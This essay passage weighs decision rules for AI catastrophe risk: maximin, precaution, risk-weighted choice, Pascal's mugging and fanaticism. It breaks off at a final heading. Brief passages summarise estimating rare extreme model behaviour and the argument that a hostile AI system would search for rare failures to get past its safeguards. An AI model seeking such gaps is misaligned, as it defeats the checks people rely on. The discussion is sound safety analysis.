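No finite set of tests can cover everything people might ask a general-purpose AI system to do. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* accepts this and calls for evidence that outsiders can check and challenge, rather than a guarantee. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) proves a similar limit: any fixed method that never approves anything unsafe cannot certify safe cases above some level of complexity. The paper suggests gathering evidence suited to each case. Its result rules out a single method that certifies every safe case, but engineers may still be able to prove useful things about a particular system.

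Even when testers can establish a limit on failures, it may not apply to real use. Kaur points out that a clean result on one set of prompts places no limit on failures in deployment unless the test prompts are related in a known way to those seen in deployment. Attempts to measure rare failures have the same weakness. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, generate random prompts, keep those that produce the most extreme behaviour, and search similar prompts for worse behaviour. They then multiply the shares that pass each stage. If a tenth pass at each of three stages, the estimated probability of behaviour that extreme is 1 in 1,000. This is the method of conditional probabilities with measurements in place of judgements, and the estimate holds only for the chosen way of generating prompts. The study also measured very long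 and repetitive answers, which waste computing power but are far from catastrophic.

Worst-case limits can mislead in ordinary computing too. Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, gives the example of Quicksort, a popular method of sorting lists, which takes roughly 20 million steps on average to sort a million items but up to about a trillion in the worst case. Programmers still use it because the bad cases are rare. Yao argues that rarity is no longer reassuring when a capable AI system has goals that conflict with people's, because the system will look for the rare cases. This is Shlegeris's argument about adversaries. It supports checking safeguards against a hostile system, but it isn't evidence that a particular system is hostile.

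Even a hostile system may not aim for the worst possible outcome, which would require it to set out to do as much harm as it could. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) note that the usual worry about AI is a system that causes disaster while pursuing something else, as people harm animals when they cut down a rainforest. Instead of comparing a system's results with the worst possible outcome, they compare them with what would happen without the system and with what the world would be like if it bore no relation to human preferences. A robot that knocks over a vase makes things slightly worse than they would have been without it, while a catastrophe undoes much of what people have built.

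Worst-case reasoning is appropriate for estimating whether an AI system's safeguards will hold, because a system that pursues resources may search hard for a way past them. It is much less appropriate for estimating how bad the result would be if they failed, because a worse result may not help the system get resources.

### Mistaking a reason to prepare for evidence

The most common mistake is to treat a good reason for preparing for an event as evidence that the event is likely. A cryptographer's assumption that there is an eavesdropper, for example, is not evidence that anyone is listening. Shlegeris recommends that people check which reason they are relying on by considering how they would answer someone who calls the scenario far-fetched. The table adapts his answers.

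| Reason for planning | Does it raise the estimated probability? | Answer to "that's far-fetched" |
|---|---|---|
| An adversary | Yes | Something is looking for that failure, so its rarity is little comfort. |
| Mostly bad options | Yes | It is about as likely as I say, so let's compare our estimates. |
| A general solution | No | Perhaps, but a solution to this case should work in easier ones. |
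| Most effective use of effort | No | I agree, but this is where work can make the most difference. |
| Many small failures | Only for the whole list | This one probably won't happen, but it is worth preventing with the others. |

The mistake could reverse the decision about the one-year delay. Suppose the best estimate of 0.05% is an average of two possibilities: a 4% chance that the risk is 1%, and a 96% chance that it is about 0.01%. Of the 400,000 lives that the delay saves in expectation, 320,000 come from the more dangerous possibility. If the delay goes ahead, researchers should therefore spend most of the year preparing for a 1% risk.

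But that possibility has only a 4% chance. An assessor who uses 1% as the estimate because research should focus on that possibility will calculate that the delay saves 8 million lives, and will approve the delay. With the correct average, the delay causes 600,000 more deaths than it prevents.

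## Choosing a rule when the probability cannot be pinned down

Sometimes the evidence supports a range of probabilities but gives no good reason to prefer any figure within it, so an assessor has no single number to use in an expected-value calculation. Suppose the risk in the one-year delay example could be anywhere from 0 to 0.2%. The break-even probability, 0.125%, lies inside that range, so the delay could either save or lose lives in expectation.

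| Risk without delay | Expected deaths without delay | Expected deaths with delay | Fewer deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 million | Without delay |
| 0.1% (midpoint) | 8 million | 8.2 million | Without delay |
| 0.2% | 16 million | 15.4 million | With delay |

### Rules that do without a single probability

Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It needs only a ranking of the outcomes, not their probabilities. In the delay example it produces a tie, because everyone might die under either option. One way to break the tie is to compare the next-worst outcomes. This counts against the delay, because if there is no catastrophe, a million people die because of the delay and nobody dies without it. Maximin gives no credit for making a catastrophe less likely unless the catastrophe becomes impossible, despite the rule's reputation for extreme caution.

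The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule that does give such credit in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989). The assessor calculates each option's expected value at every probability in the range and chooses the option whose lowest result is best. Both options do worst at 0.2%, where the expected deaths are 15.4 million with the delay and 16 million without it, so the rule favours the delay.

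The minimax regret rule is to choose the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how far an option falls short of the best one available. If the risk is 0, delaying loses 1 million lives for nothing. If it is 0.2%, not delaying loses 0.6 million more lives than delaying would. Not delaying has the smaller maximum regret, so it is the choice under this rule.

Expected value at the midpoint of the range also opposes it, by 8.2 million deaths to 8 million. Minimax regret always gives the same answer as the midpoint here, because there are only two options and each equal increase in the risk adds the same amount to the case for delay. An assessor might defend the midpoint by treating every figure in the range as equally likely. The legal scholar Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, calls that assumption arbitrary, because someone who knows nothing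 about the probabilities has no reason to think them equal.

The answers depend heavily on where the range ends. Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule favours the delay whenever the top of the range is above 0.125%, however low the bottom is. Raising the top from 0.2% to 0.3% would make minimax regret favour the delay as well. Both rules would also favour it if the range ran from 0.05%, the original example's best estimate, to 1%, its worst plausible estimate. People who think they disagree about decision rules may therefore disagree instead about which probabilities are plausible.

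Another problem with minimax regret is that a rejected option can change the choice between the others. Suppose a longer delay would halve the risk but lead to 5 million deaths. At a risk of 0.2%, this delay would bring expected deaths down to 13 million, so the largest regret rises to 3 million for not delaying and 2.4 million for the one-year delay. The longer delay has a largest regret of 5 million, so the assessor rejects it but now prefers the one-year delay to none.

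These rules can favour different actions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes an example by Sven Ove Hansson in which a lake seems to be dying. Adding iron acetate might save it, might be unnecessary, or might fail, and would do some harm to animals that drink the water. Minimax regret favours adding the chemical, because doing nothing could lose a lake that the chemical would have saved. Maximin favours doing nothing, because the worst outcome of adding the chemical is a dead lake and harmed animals, while the worst outcome of doing nothing is only a dead lake.

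### The case for using the worst expected value

Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule can explain a common betting pattern. Suppose two urns each hold 100 balls, all red or black. Urn A has 50 of each colour, but nobody knows the mixture in urn B. A person wins $100 for correctly naming the colour of a ball drawn at random. Many people would rather bet on urn A, whichever colour they have to name. No single probability for urn B explains this, because the chances of red and black there would both have to be below 50%. But if urn B could hold any mixture, a bet on either colour has a lowest expected value of $0, compared with $50 for urn A.

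Gilboa and Schmeidler also derive the rule from conditions that a reasonable person's preferences might meet, since people's habits don't show that it is wise. One condition is that someone who likes two bets equally should like a mixture of them at least as much. For example, tossing a fair coin to decide which colour to name for urn B gives a 50% chance of winning whatever the urn holds, so a cautious person has good reason to prefer the coin toss to naming a colour directly.

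Ordinary expected-value reasoning meets the same conditions, with a range that contains only one probability. The conditions do not specify how wide the range should be, and in the delay example the upper end of the range determines the choice.

*Objective and Subjective Rationality* combines the rule with a stricter test. A choice is "objectively rational" if its expected value is at least as high as the alternative's at every probability in the range, and "subjectively rational" if its lowest expected value in the range is at least as high as the alternative's lowest. The delay would pass both tests if the range were 0.2% to 1%, but only the subjective one if it were 0 to 0.2%. In the second case, recommending the delay is defensible, but the person recommending it can't say that the evidence requires everyone to agree.

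### Rawls's conditions and the precautionary principle

Few people defend maximin as a rule for every choice. Between an option worth 6 or 7 and another worth 5 or 15, it favours the one worth 6 or 7, giving up a large possible gain to avoid a small possible loss. The best-known account of when it is appropriate comes from John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls asked what principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know what position they would have in it. He argued that maximin suits a choice with these features:

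- **No reliable probabilities:** people cannot say with any confidence how likely the outcomes are.
- **Little to gain:** they care very little about what they might get above the minimum that maximin secures.
- **Unacceptable alternatives:** the options they reject could have outcomes they could hardly accept.

Rawls considered maximin a rule of thumb for special circumstances, and thought the case for it was strongest when all these features were present to a high degree.

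In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner used Rawls's conditions to sharpen the precautionary principle, a family of rules that call for protection against serious harm before it is proved. Under the Rio Declaration, adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The Wingspread statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists wrote in 1998, goes further and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the risky activity. Neither specifies how plausible a threat must be. Gardiner's version calls for avoiding the worst case when all of Rawls's conditions hold and the threat is realistic.

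Gardiner gives the example of a choice between two gambles with unknown odds. In the first, you receive either $100 or a bullet, and in the second, either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Almost anyone would choose the second, but the example is convincing largely because the first offers so little extra. If it offered a cure for a child's fatal illness instead of $100, many parents would hesitate, although the worst outcomes would be the same and the odds would still be unknown.

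*There is no core to precaution* (2009) expresses doubt that any one principle can capture what people mean by precaution. It argues that several safety practices from navigation together match people's intuitions better than Gardiner's rule does. This makes it harder to treat his conditions as a definition of precaution, but they can still help in judging a particular argument for maximin.

### Whether advanced AI meets the conditions

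Advanced AI is fairly close to a case where no reliable probabilities exist. Sunstein asks whether the chance that AI will do horrific harm within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%, and suggests that nobody has a sound basis for an answer. But he distinguishes complete uncertainty, which he thinks is rare, from cases where people can at least put limits on a probability. An assessor who is confident that the risk is between 0 and 0.2% already knows a lot about it. The case for a rule that ignores probabilities weakens as the range narrows.

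In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, the law professor Tokson (2024) calls AI a prime example of a technology that suits a maximin strategy. He is replying to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy. Tokson accepts that the estimates are rough but thinks they have some basis in the tasks on which AI already beats people, the systems that have pursued the wrong goals, and the many species that people have driven to extinction.

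The better this defence of the estimates is, the less Tokson needs maximin. He also cites a survey in which most AI experts put the risk of extinction or something similar at 10% or more. At that level, expected-value reasoning already favours the one-year delay. His argument is strongest as a case against waiting for precise numbers, and that case doesn't depend on maximin.

The condition that people have little to gain is the most disputed. Sunstein objects that removing AI's worst cases would also mean losing extraordinary gains in wealth, health and safety. Bostrom's comparison with a risky operation rests on the same hope of large gains, because the patient might live to see a cure. In The Cognitive Revolution's debate *Superintelligence*, the physicist Max Tegmark and the policy analyst Dean Ball disagree in a similar way over a proposed ban on developing superintelligence until there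 is broad scientific consensus and public support. Tegmark takes a precautionary position, while Ball puts more emphasis on experimentation and competition.

Defenders of maximin can reply that large gains may still matter little beside an extreme loss. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Jonathan Aldred's view that some outcomes are so bad that no gain can outweigh them. This is plausible when the gain is money and the loss is human extinction, but harder to accept when both the gain and the loss are lives. Catriona McKinnon makes a related argument about climate change, comparing a catastrophe with the money wasted on precautions that proved unnecessary. In the delay example, an unnecessary precaution leads to a million deaths, which are much harder to dismiss than wasted money.

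The answer also depends on the precaution. The basic safety requirements that Tokson supports for the most advanced models might delay AI's benefits only slightly, while a permanent ban could mean giving up most of them. But Rawls's condition also requires the cautious option to secure an acceptable minimum, and modest precautions may not do this. The one-year delay, for example, leaves nine-tenths of the risk in place. A permanent ban might come closer to removing the risk, but it would meet Rawls's condition only if people cared very little about everything that advanced AI could offer.

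Human extinction is clearly an unacceptable outcome, but it remains possible with or without the delay, whereas Rawls had in mind a cautious option that avoids it. Gardiner's requirement that the threat be realistic is also a problem because, as Sunstein points out, dismissing an outcome as unrealistic involves a judgement about its probability. Maximin doesn't need exact probabilities, but someone still has to decide which possibilities are too unlikely to consider.

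Rawls's conditions therefore give little support to using literal maximin for partial precautions such as the delay. Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule is more useful for these because it accounts for reductions in risk. Even so, an assessor has to defend the highest probability in the range and explain why the assessment should use only that figure.

### Remote dangers and forbidden choices

The economist John Harsanyi objected in 1975 that maximin makes ordinary choices depend on remote possibilities. Suppose someone in New York can take a dull, badly paid job there or an interesting, well-paid one in Chicago, but would have to fly to Chicago on a plane that might crash. On this description, the worst outcome of going is death and the worst outcome of staying is a dull, badly paid job, so maximin requires staying. By the same reasoning, people should never cross a street to do something enjoyable.

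Rawls's conditions exclude this example, because people have good evidence about the safety of flying and care about having a better job. Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule also avoids the result, because when everyone knows the probability of a crash, the range of probabilities contains only one tiny value and the rule becomes ordinary expected value.

The objection is harder to answer when remote dangers have no known probabilities. Sunstein imagines a society that faces as many as 1,000 potentially catastrophic hazards of this kind, along with many that are terrible but not catastrophic, some with a 90% chance of happening. If the society follows maximin, it may spend everything on one potential catastrophe and have nothing left for the disasters that are very likely. Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule could lead to a similar mistake if a far-fetched story were enough to raise the top of the probability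 range from 0.2% to 5%.

Some economists have argued that only people with an unlimited aversion to risk would use maximin. Sunstein disagrees when the probabilities are completely unknown. A person who takes a bad deal to avoid a one-in-a-million danger is extremely averse to risk, but someone with no idea of the odds can't know whether the danger is that unlikely. He accepts that the criticism can apply when people know that a probability is small, such as between 0.02% and 0.05%. The range in the delay example is also low, so the criticism has some force there.

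In *The Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein argues that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid doing nothing as well as acting, because both carry risks. For AI, such a principle would rule out development because it might cause a catastrophe. It would also rule out delay, because people might die waiting for treatments or a careless developer might take the lead.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Alan Randall and Daniel Steel's answer to the charge that every precautionary principle is paralysing. Most versions apply only to severe harms, and the dangers of acting and not acting are seldom equal. A sensible version can also require that a precaution not create a greater threat than the one it addresses. But a million deaths from delay are also a severe harm, so anyone applying the principle has to compare them with the harm from AI. If they compare both the size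 and the likelihood of the harms, the principle begins to resemble expected-value reasoning.

Sunstein thinks that weak versions of the precautionary principle, such as the Rio Declaration's, are trivial, because nobody demands absolute proof before acting. Steel replies that even a weak version rules out decision methods that let governments treat uncertainty as an excuse for inaction. This restriction is modest but useful, since officials who don't want to act can easily keep asking for more evidence.

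### Sunstein's limited case for maximin

In *Maximin* (2020), Sunstein says the maximin rule is generally "a terrible idea" for regulation, but lists four circumstances in which it is attractive. In two of them, the worst case is likely enough or bad enough that expected value supports eliminating it anyway. In a third, extreme outcomes are more likely than merely bad ones. In the fourth, uncertainty is so deep that nobody can assign probabilities.

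In his 2024 essay, he proposes roughly comparing gains and losses in cases of deep uncertainty. Regulators can ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and how much people would lose by avoiding it. Suppose that allowing a new technology, compared with banning it, could produce anything from a gain of $2 billion a year to a loss of $10 million. Maximin would require a ban, but a sensible regulator might accept the small possible loss. A ban would make much more sense if the possible gain were $10 million and the possible loss $2 billion.

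AI is a difficult case for this method because it could cause human extinction but could also bring what Sunstein calls "miracles". He says no simple rule can settle the hardest cases and people have to use their judgement. He still considers strong protective measures reasonable when the probability of a genuine catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, and he names AI as a possible example. He accepts that this may lead to too many precautions.

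### Buchak's risk-weighted rule

People can also be cautious when they know the probabilities, by giving extra weight to worse outcomes. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* treats this risk avoidance as a basis for worst-case reasoning separate from ambiguity aversion, which is a dislike of unknown probabilities.

In *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, Buchak (2019) sets out a rule for risk avoidance. Her example is a choice between law school and music school. Law school offers a 99% chance of a career worth 1, and music school a 10% chance of a career worth 10. Failure in either is worth 0. The expected values are 0.99 for law and 1 for music, so expected-value reasoning favours music. Buchak thinks a reasonable person could accept these numbers and still choose law.

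Her rule starts with an option's worst outcome and adds the value of each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight. The weight depends on the probability of getting at least that improvement. If the weight equals that probability, the result is ordinary expected value. A cautious person uses a smaller weight, such as the probability squared. Law school is then worth 0.99² × 1, or about 0.98, and music school is worth 0.1² × 10, or 0.1.

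Maximin is the extreme case in which possible improvements get no weight. Buchak considers that unreasonable, and she rejects minimax regret because it ignores every regret except the largest. She suggests, very tentatively, that caring roughly five times as much about the worse half of the possible outcomes as about the better half is close to the limit of reasonable caution. Raising probabilities to the power of 2.5 gives roughly that weighting.

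In the delay example, this weighting treats a small risk of catastrophe as about two and a half times its actual probability, so the break-even probability falls from 0.125% to about 0.05%. At the 0.1% midpoint used in this section, the weighted death toll is about 19 million with the delay and 20 million without it. A cautious assessor would therefore choose the delay, even though it has the worse expected value at that risk. At a risk of 0.01%, the same assessor would reject it.

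Buchak argues that anyone choosing for another person, including a government, should assume the most cautious reasonable attitude to risk unless they know that the person feels differently. For example, a carpool driver who finds the seatbelts broken needs the passengers' permission to drive anyway, but not to repair the seatbelts and arrive late. Nobody can ask future people about their attitude to risk, so Buchak concludes that climate policy should be very cautious.

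Like climate change, an AI catastrophe would affect future people, so Buchak's argument about the climate gives some support to delaying advanced AI. But the people who would die because of the delay haven't agreed to that risk either, and a seriously ill patient may see waiting as the greater risk. Buchak leaves open what to do when a policy could be wonderful for people now alive and terrible for those who come later. Advanced AI may well present that choice, so her conclusion about the climate doesn't automatically apply to it.

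### When caution counts against survival

Risk aversion doesn't always favor preventing extinction, because some futures might be worse than extinction. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) examines what this means for longtermism, the view that the most urgent priorities are to ensure a long future for humanity and improve the lives in it.

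In his model, humanity has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a long happy future, in which 10 billion people at a time live wonderful lives for a billion years. It has a 1 in 10 million chance of a long miserable future, which is as bad as the happy one is good. The other possibilities are extinction within a century and a middling future, and the middling future is by far the most likely of the four. If people make extinction less likely, the chances of the other three outcomes rise in proportion. The happy future is 100 times as likely as the miserable one, so expected-value reasoning strongly favours preventing extinction.

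Suppose a moderately cautious person uses a rule like Buchak's and raises probabilities to the power of 1.5. The weight on the happy future falls to about 1 in 32 million, while the weight on the miserable future rises to about 1 in 7 million, almost five times as much. Preventing extinction makes both futures more likely, so under this rule, it is harmful on balance, and hastening extinction is better than doing nothing.

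Pettigrew doesn't conclude that anyone should try to end humanity. He expects many readers to reject longtermist ideas about value or morality instead, but he stays neutral. Alternatively, the risk-weighted rule may be wrong for such choices. People find the rule attractive because it fits their ordinary caution about careers and money, but that caution doesn't lead them to favour ending humanity over accepting a 1 in 10 million chance of a terrible future.

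The result also depends on numbers that nobody can measure. If the happy future were 300 times as likely as the miserable one instead of 100 times, the same weighting would favour preventing extinction. The model assumes that preventing extinction leaves the balance between happy and miserable futures unchanged. A cautious person would still value work that made a miserable future less likely, even if it did nothing to prevent extinction.

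## Deciding how small a probability may still settle the choice

In Pettigrew's model, a 1 in 10 million chance can determine whether preventing extinction is worthwhile, because a billion years of future lives are at stake. Counting future lives can also let a small chance decide the choice about the one-year delay. If a billion people were alive at any time over the next billion years, and each lived for 100 years, extinction now would prevent 10¹⁶ lives.

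Suppose the risk of catastrophe is only 0.00002%, as Thorstad estimated. The delay would remove a tenth of that risk, or 1 chance in 50 million.

| Lives at stake | Expected lives that delay saves | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion (people alive today) | 160 | 1 in 800 |
| 10¹⁶ | 200 million | 1 in a billion |
| 10²⁴ (if humanity also spread far beyond Earth) | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 1 in 10¹⁷ |

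At this risk, the delay is a terrible choice if only people now alive count, because it still leads to a million deaths, but an excellent one if future people count equally. A large enough future population can justify the delay however small the estimated risk is.

### Pascal's mugging

In the 17th century, Blaise Pascal argued that people should bet on God's existence, because even a small chance of eternal happiness is worth more than anything they would give up. *Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky, 2007) describes a version without infinite rewards. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. In this arrow notation, that number is far larger than 3↑↑↑3, which is itself a tower of exponents about 7.6 trillion threes high.

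One standard way to assign probabilities gives a claim less weight the longer its shortest full description is. But the mugger can describe a gigantic number in a few symbols, so the threatened harm grows much faster than its probability shrinks, and anyone who multiplies the two will pay. Yudkowsky would sooner doubt his own understanding of rationality than hand over the money, and he presented the case as an unsolved puzzle. He worried that an AI would follow the calculation strictly because it lacked the common sense that leads a person to refuse.

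Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turns the puzzle into a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises a large reward the next day. Pascal first objects, with good reason, that the mugger is much less likely to deliver 20,000 livres than 100. The mugger then claims magic powers that would let him keep any promise. Pascal puts the chance that this is true, and that the mugger will keep his word, at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, and the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days. The offer is worth 100 happy days in expectation, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

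In the Pascal's mugging thought experiment, Pascal's mistake may have been to settle on a probability before hearing the mugger's offer. If the probability falls at least as fast as the promised reward grows, a bigger promise never has a higher expected value. This is a sensible way to treat a stranger with a motive to exaggerate. It is less useful against the argument from future lives, because that argument relies on Earth staying habitable for a billion years, a figure nobody made up to get someone's money.

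### The devil's deals

Fanaticism is the view that even a tiny chance of a large enough good can be better than any certain good. Kosonen's *Expected Value Fanaticism* gives the example of a charity with a 1 in 10²⁶ chance of saving 10²⁷ people. It saves ten people in expectation, so expected-value reasoning favours it over a charity certain to save one, even though the first charity will almost certainly save nobody.

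Most people find it hard to accept that a tiny chance of an enormous reward could settle a choice, but *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that rejecting this is also hard. Suppose you are dying and hold a ticket for one more happy year. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket with a 99.9% chance of ten years, then for one with a 99.8% chance of 100 years, and so on. Each exchange looks like a bargain because it multiplies the years by ten and lowers the chance by only a thousandth of its value. After 50,000 exchanges, the reward is 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, but the chance of getting it is less than 1 in 10²¹, so you will almost certainly die that night.

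There are three ways to respond:

- Accept that the last ticket is better than the one you started with. This is fanaticism, which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness.
- Refuse one of the exchanges, and hold that no increase in the reward could make up for that tiny drop in probability. They call this timidity.
- Accept that every exchange is an improvement, but deny that the last ticket is better than the original. This means giving up transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

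Giving up transitivity has an obvious disadvantage. Someone who prefers each new ticket to the one before, but prefers the original to the last, could pay a small fee for every exchange and end up with the original ticket and less money. Beckstead and Thomas are not inclined to give up transitivity, though they think their paradox is a fair reason to become more confident in doing so.

### What timidity costs

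Beckstead and Thomas test timidity with a raffle. You have a 10% chance of winning, and if you win, a machine saves 1,000 people. An engineer offers to make it save 10,000 instead, with a 1% chance of a malfunction in which it saves only 999. This is clearly an improvement. The engineer repeats the offer, each time multiplying the number saved if the machine works by ten and subtracting one from the number saved if it malfunctions, while the chance of malfunction stays at 1%. After 1,000 changes, you have a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people and otherwise save nobody. Anyone who thinks that no number of lives could justify the drop from 10% to 9.9% must refuse one of the engineer's improvements.

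A natural way to defend timidity is to set an upper limit on how good things can be, so that extra benefits count for less and less as the total approaches it. But then the value of helping people here depends on what has happened elsewhere. If remote galaxies were once full of happy lives, the universe might already be close to the limit. Greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of very poor people would then be worth almost nothing.

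Kosonen sets out a more general argument that leads to fanaticism, which works as follows with some invented numbers. Somebody will draw one of 100 numbered tickets. A safe option saves one person whatever the draw, while a risky option saves 99 people on tickets 1 and 2 and nobody otherwise. The same draw determines how many people a rescue on a distant planet will save, and you can't affect that rescue. It saves nobody on tickets 1 and 2, one person on ticket 3, two on ticket 4, and so on up to 98 on ticket 100. Adding both places together gives these chances:

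| Total number of people saved | With the safe option | With the risky option |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1% |
| Each number from 2 to 98 | 1% | 1% |
| 99 | 1% | 2% |

The risky option differs only in replacing a 1% chance of saving one person with a 1% chance of saving 99, so it must be better overall. If the distant rescue is irrelevant to your choice, the risky option must also be better on its own. A 2% chance isn't tiny, but the same argument works for any probability if the number of lives is large enough. To avoid fanaticism, you have to either let the distant planet affect your decision or reject an option with better odds overall.

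Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) makes the result stranger by replacing the planet with the ancient Indus Valley civilisation. People who reject fanaticism may have to choose a risky option while uncertain how well life went there, even though they may know that years of archaeology would lead them to reverse that choice, whatever the archaeologists found. Wilkinson considers this more absurd than fanaticism. He also distrusts ordinary intuitions about small probabilities, citing an experiment in which people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss.

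Kosonen replies that the principles behind such arguments can conflict. Suppose a game saves 2 people if a coin lands heads on the first toss, 4 if the first head comes on the second toss, 8 if it comes on the third, and so on without limit. Another game always saves one person fewer, so it is worse. But one can set up two copies of each game so that both pairs have exactly the same odds for the total number saved. In cases like this, the principle that distant events don't matter contradicts the principle that better odds are better. Defenders of fanaticism can limit their argument to choices with a finite number of outcomes, such as the ticket draw. That keeps the argument valid, but makes it less obvious that people must accept its principles.

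### What fanaticism costs

The coin game is also a problem for fanaticism. Someone who values lives without limit would prefer playing the game to any result it could produce, so however many people it saved, they would give up that result to play again.

Beckstead and Thomas argue that fanatics also become obsessed with infinite rewards. If a tiny chance of a large enough finite reward is better than a certain good, the same chance of an infinite reward must be better still. They imagine that our descendants could use their resources either to build a utopia or to search for a way to create infinite value. The search is hopeless, and the evidence against it keeps growing. Fanatical descendants would probably spend nearly everything on it anyway, and stop only if they became completely certain that it would fail.

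Fanaticism might recommend much the same actions as ordinary reasoning today, because a civilisation that survives and flourishes is better able to find any infinite good. But the reasons would be odd. For example, the main reason not to smoke would be the chance of living until somebody discovered how to give you infinite value, and avoiding lung cancer would be a minor benefit.

Someone who rejects fanaticism may still act on it. Suppose they are 99% confident that value has an upper limit and 1% confident that it doesn't. If they average the two views as expected-value reasoning averages outcomes, the unlimited view will determine their choice whenever the stakes are large enough. One way to avoid this is to act only on the view that seems more likely.

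Together, these arguments make it hard to call fanaticism a simple error. They give less reason to act on a real-world estimate of 1 in 50 million, because they take the probabilities as given.

### Ignoring tiny probabilities

The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed a simpler remedy in 1714, treating very small probabilities as zero. *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (Monton, 2019) defends this policy whatever the stakes. One of Monton's reasons is that maximizing expected value works well over a long enough series of choices, but a person who keeps taking extreme long shots will almost certainly die before one succeeds. Wilkinson replies that moral choices affect the whole world, where so many people are making decisions that some long shots will succeed. This is a good reply for a one-in-a-million chance that millions of people take, but it is less convincing for a chance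 so small that we couldn't expect it to succeed even once in human history.

The main difficulty is deciding what counts as one possibility. Suppose an assessor ignores any possibility with a probability below 0.01%. A 1% risk of AI catastrophe is well above that limit, but the assessor could split it into 1,000 branches of 0.001% each, according to which system fails and in which month, and then ignore every branch. *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* makes the same point about a pandemic that ends humanity between 1 and 2 p.m. on 4 January 2055. The chance for any one hour may be negligible, but it would be mad to dismiss the whole risk of such a pandemic for that reason.

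Beckstead and Thomas describe a version that avoids this problem. The assessor ranks outcomes from worst to best and ignores only the extreme ends of the ranking, except to break ties. The 1,000 branches all end in the same catastrophe, so their probabilities add up to 1%. But this version still has the strange result that a chance of saving 10⁸⁰ lives just below the threshold is no better than a chance of saving one life just above it. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise rule of this kind either leads to similarly fanatical choices or makes a person's preferences circular.

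Barrington's *Deontological decision theory* (2022) points out that people who exclude a possibility become indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one, and between a bad outcome and a much worse one. An assessor who ignores probabilities below 0.01% wouldn't object if a developer raised the risk of extinction from 1 in a billion to 1 in 20,000, although this would mean about 400,000 more expected deaths.

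A related problem arises when many people share a task. In *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, Kosonen (2023) considers whether people who ignore small probabilities can still have reason to care about the distant future. The Effective Altruism Forum's *Summary* of the paper includes the example of an asteroid heading for Earth. Suppose each of many attempts to deflect it has a tiny chance of success, but together they would probably succeed. If everyone ignores their own tiny chance, nobody tries and the asteroid hits. It therefore seems better to apply any threshold to the chance that people succeed together than to each person's own chance.

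### When a remote possibility decides everything

Even someone who accepts fanaticism in theory should worry that, in an actual assessment, it can leave little reason to collect evidence about AI. With 10¹⁶ future lives at stake, the delay breaks even at a risk of 1 in a billion. New evidence could lower the estimate from 1% to 0.00002%, a factor of 50,000, without changing the decision, and almost nothing that researchers could plausibly find would change it.

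The size of the imagined harm then matters more than how likely it is. If one adviser warns of losing 10¹⁶ lives and another warns of losing 10²⁴, the second can prevail even if that loss is 10 million times less likely. One reader of Yudkowsky's puzzle objected that anybody could control such a decision-maker by making unfounded claims with big enough numbers.

Remote possibilities can also favour the opposite choice. A year without advanced AI might leave humanity slightly more exposed to another disaster, such as an engineered pandemic that AI could have helped to stop. The delay lowers the risk from AI by 2 in 100 million. If it also raised the risk of extinction from other causes by 3 in 100 million, it would lose 100 million lives in expectation instead of saving 200 million. Nobody can estimate either number well enough to know which is larger. A proper expected-value calculation would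 include both, but people usually start with the disaster they are already worried about and may never look for the other one.

Likelier harms barely affect the calculation. The million deaths that the delay causes are 0.5 per cent of the 200 million lives it supposedly saves. A million deaths from malaria, or from an AI-assisted attack on hospitals, would carry as little weight even if they were nearly certain.

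### How many future lives to count

The figure of 10¹⁶ is doubtful. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that such calculations greatly overstate the value of reducing existential risk, partly because they ignore the other dangers humanity would still face. Suppose, for illustration, that those dangers came to a 1% risk of extinction every century. Humanity would then last about another 100 centuries on average. With a billion people per century, that is 10¹¹ future lives, and at a risk of 0.00002% the delay would save about 2,000 lives instead of 200 million.

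However, if there is even a 1% chance that humanity will soon become almost completely safe and last the full billion years, the expected number of future lives is about 10¹⁴. The delay would then save about 2 million lives, twice as many as would be lost by waiting. Thorstad's correction therefore reverses the decision only if the assessor is very confident that the other dangers will continue.

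At the example's best estimate of 0.05%, the delay would break even with only 20 billion lives at stake. That is the 8 billion people now alive plus 12 billion more, roughly the number who will be born in the next century if births continue at today's rate. An assessor could therefore support the delay for the sake of the next few generations, without relying on a tiny probability or a billion-year future.

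### Is concern about AI a Pascal's mugging?

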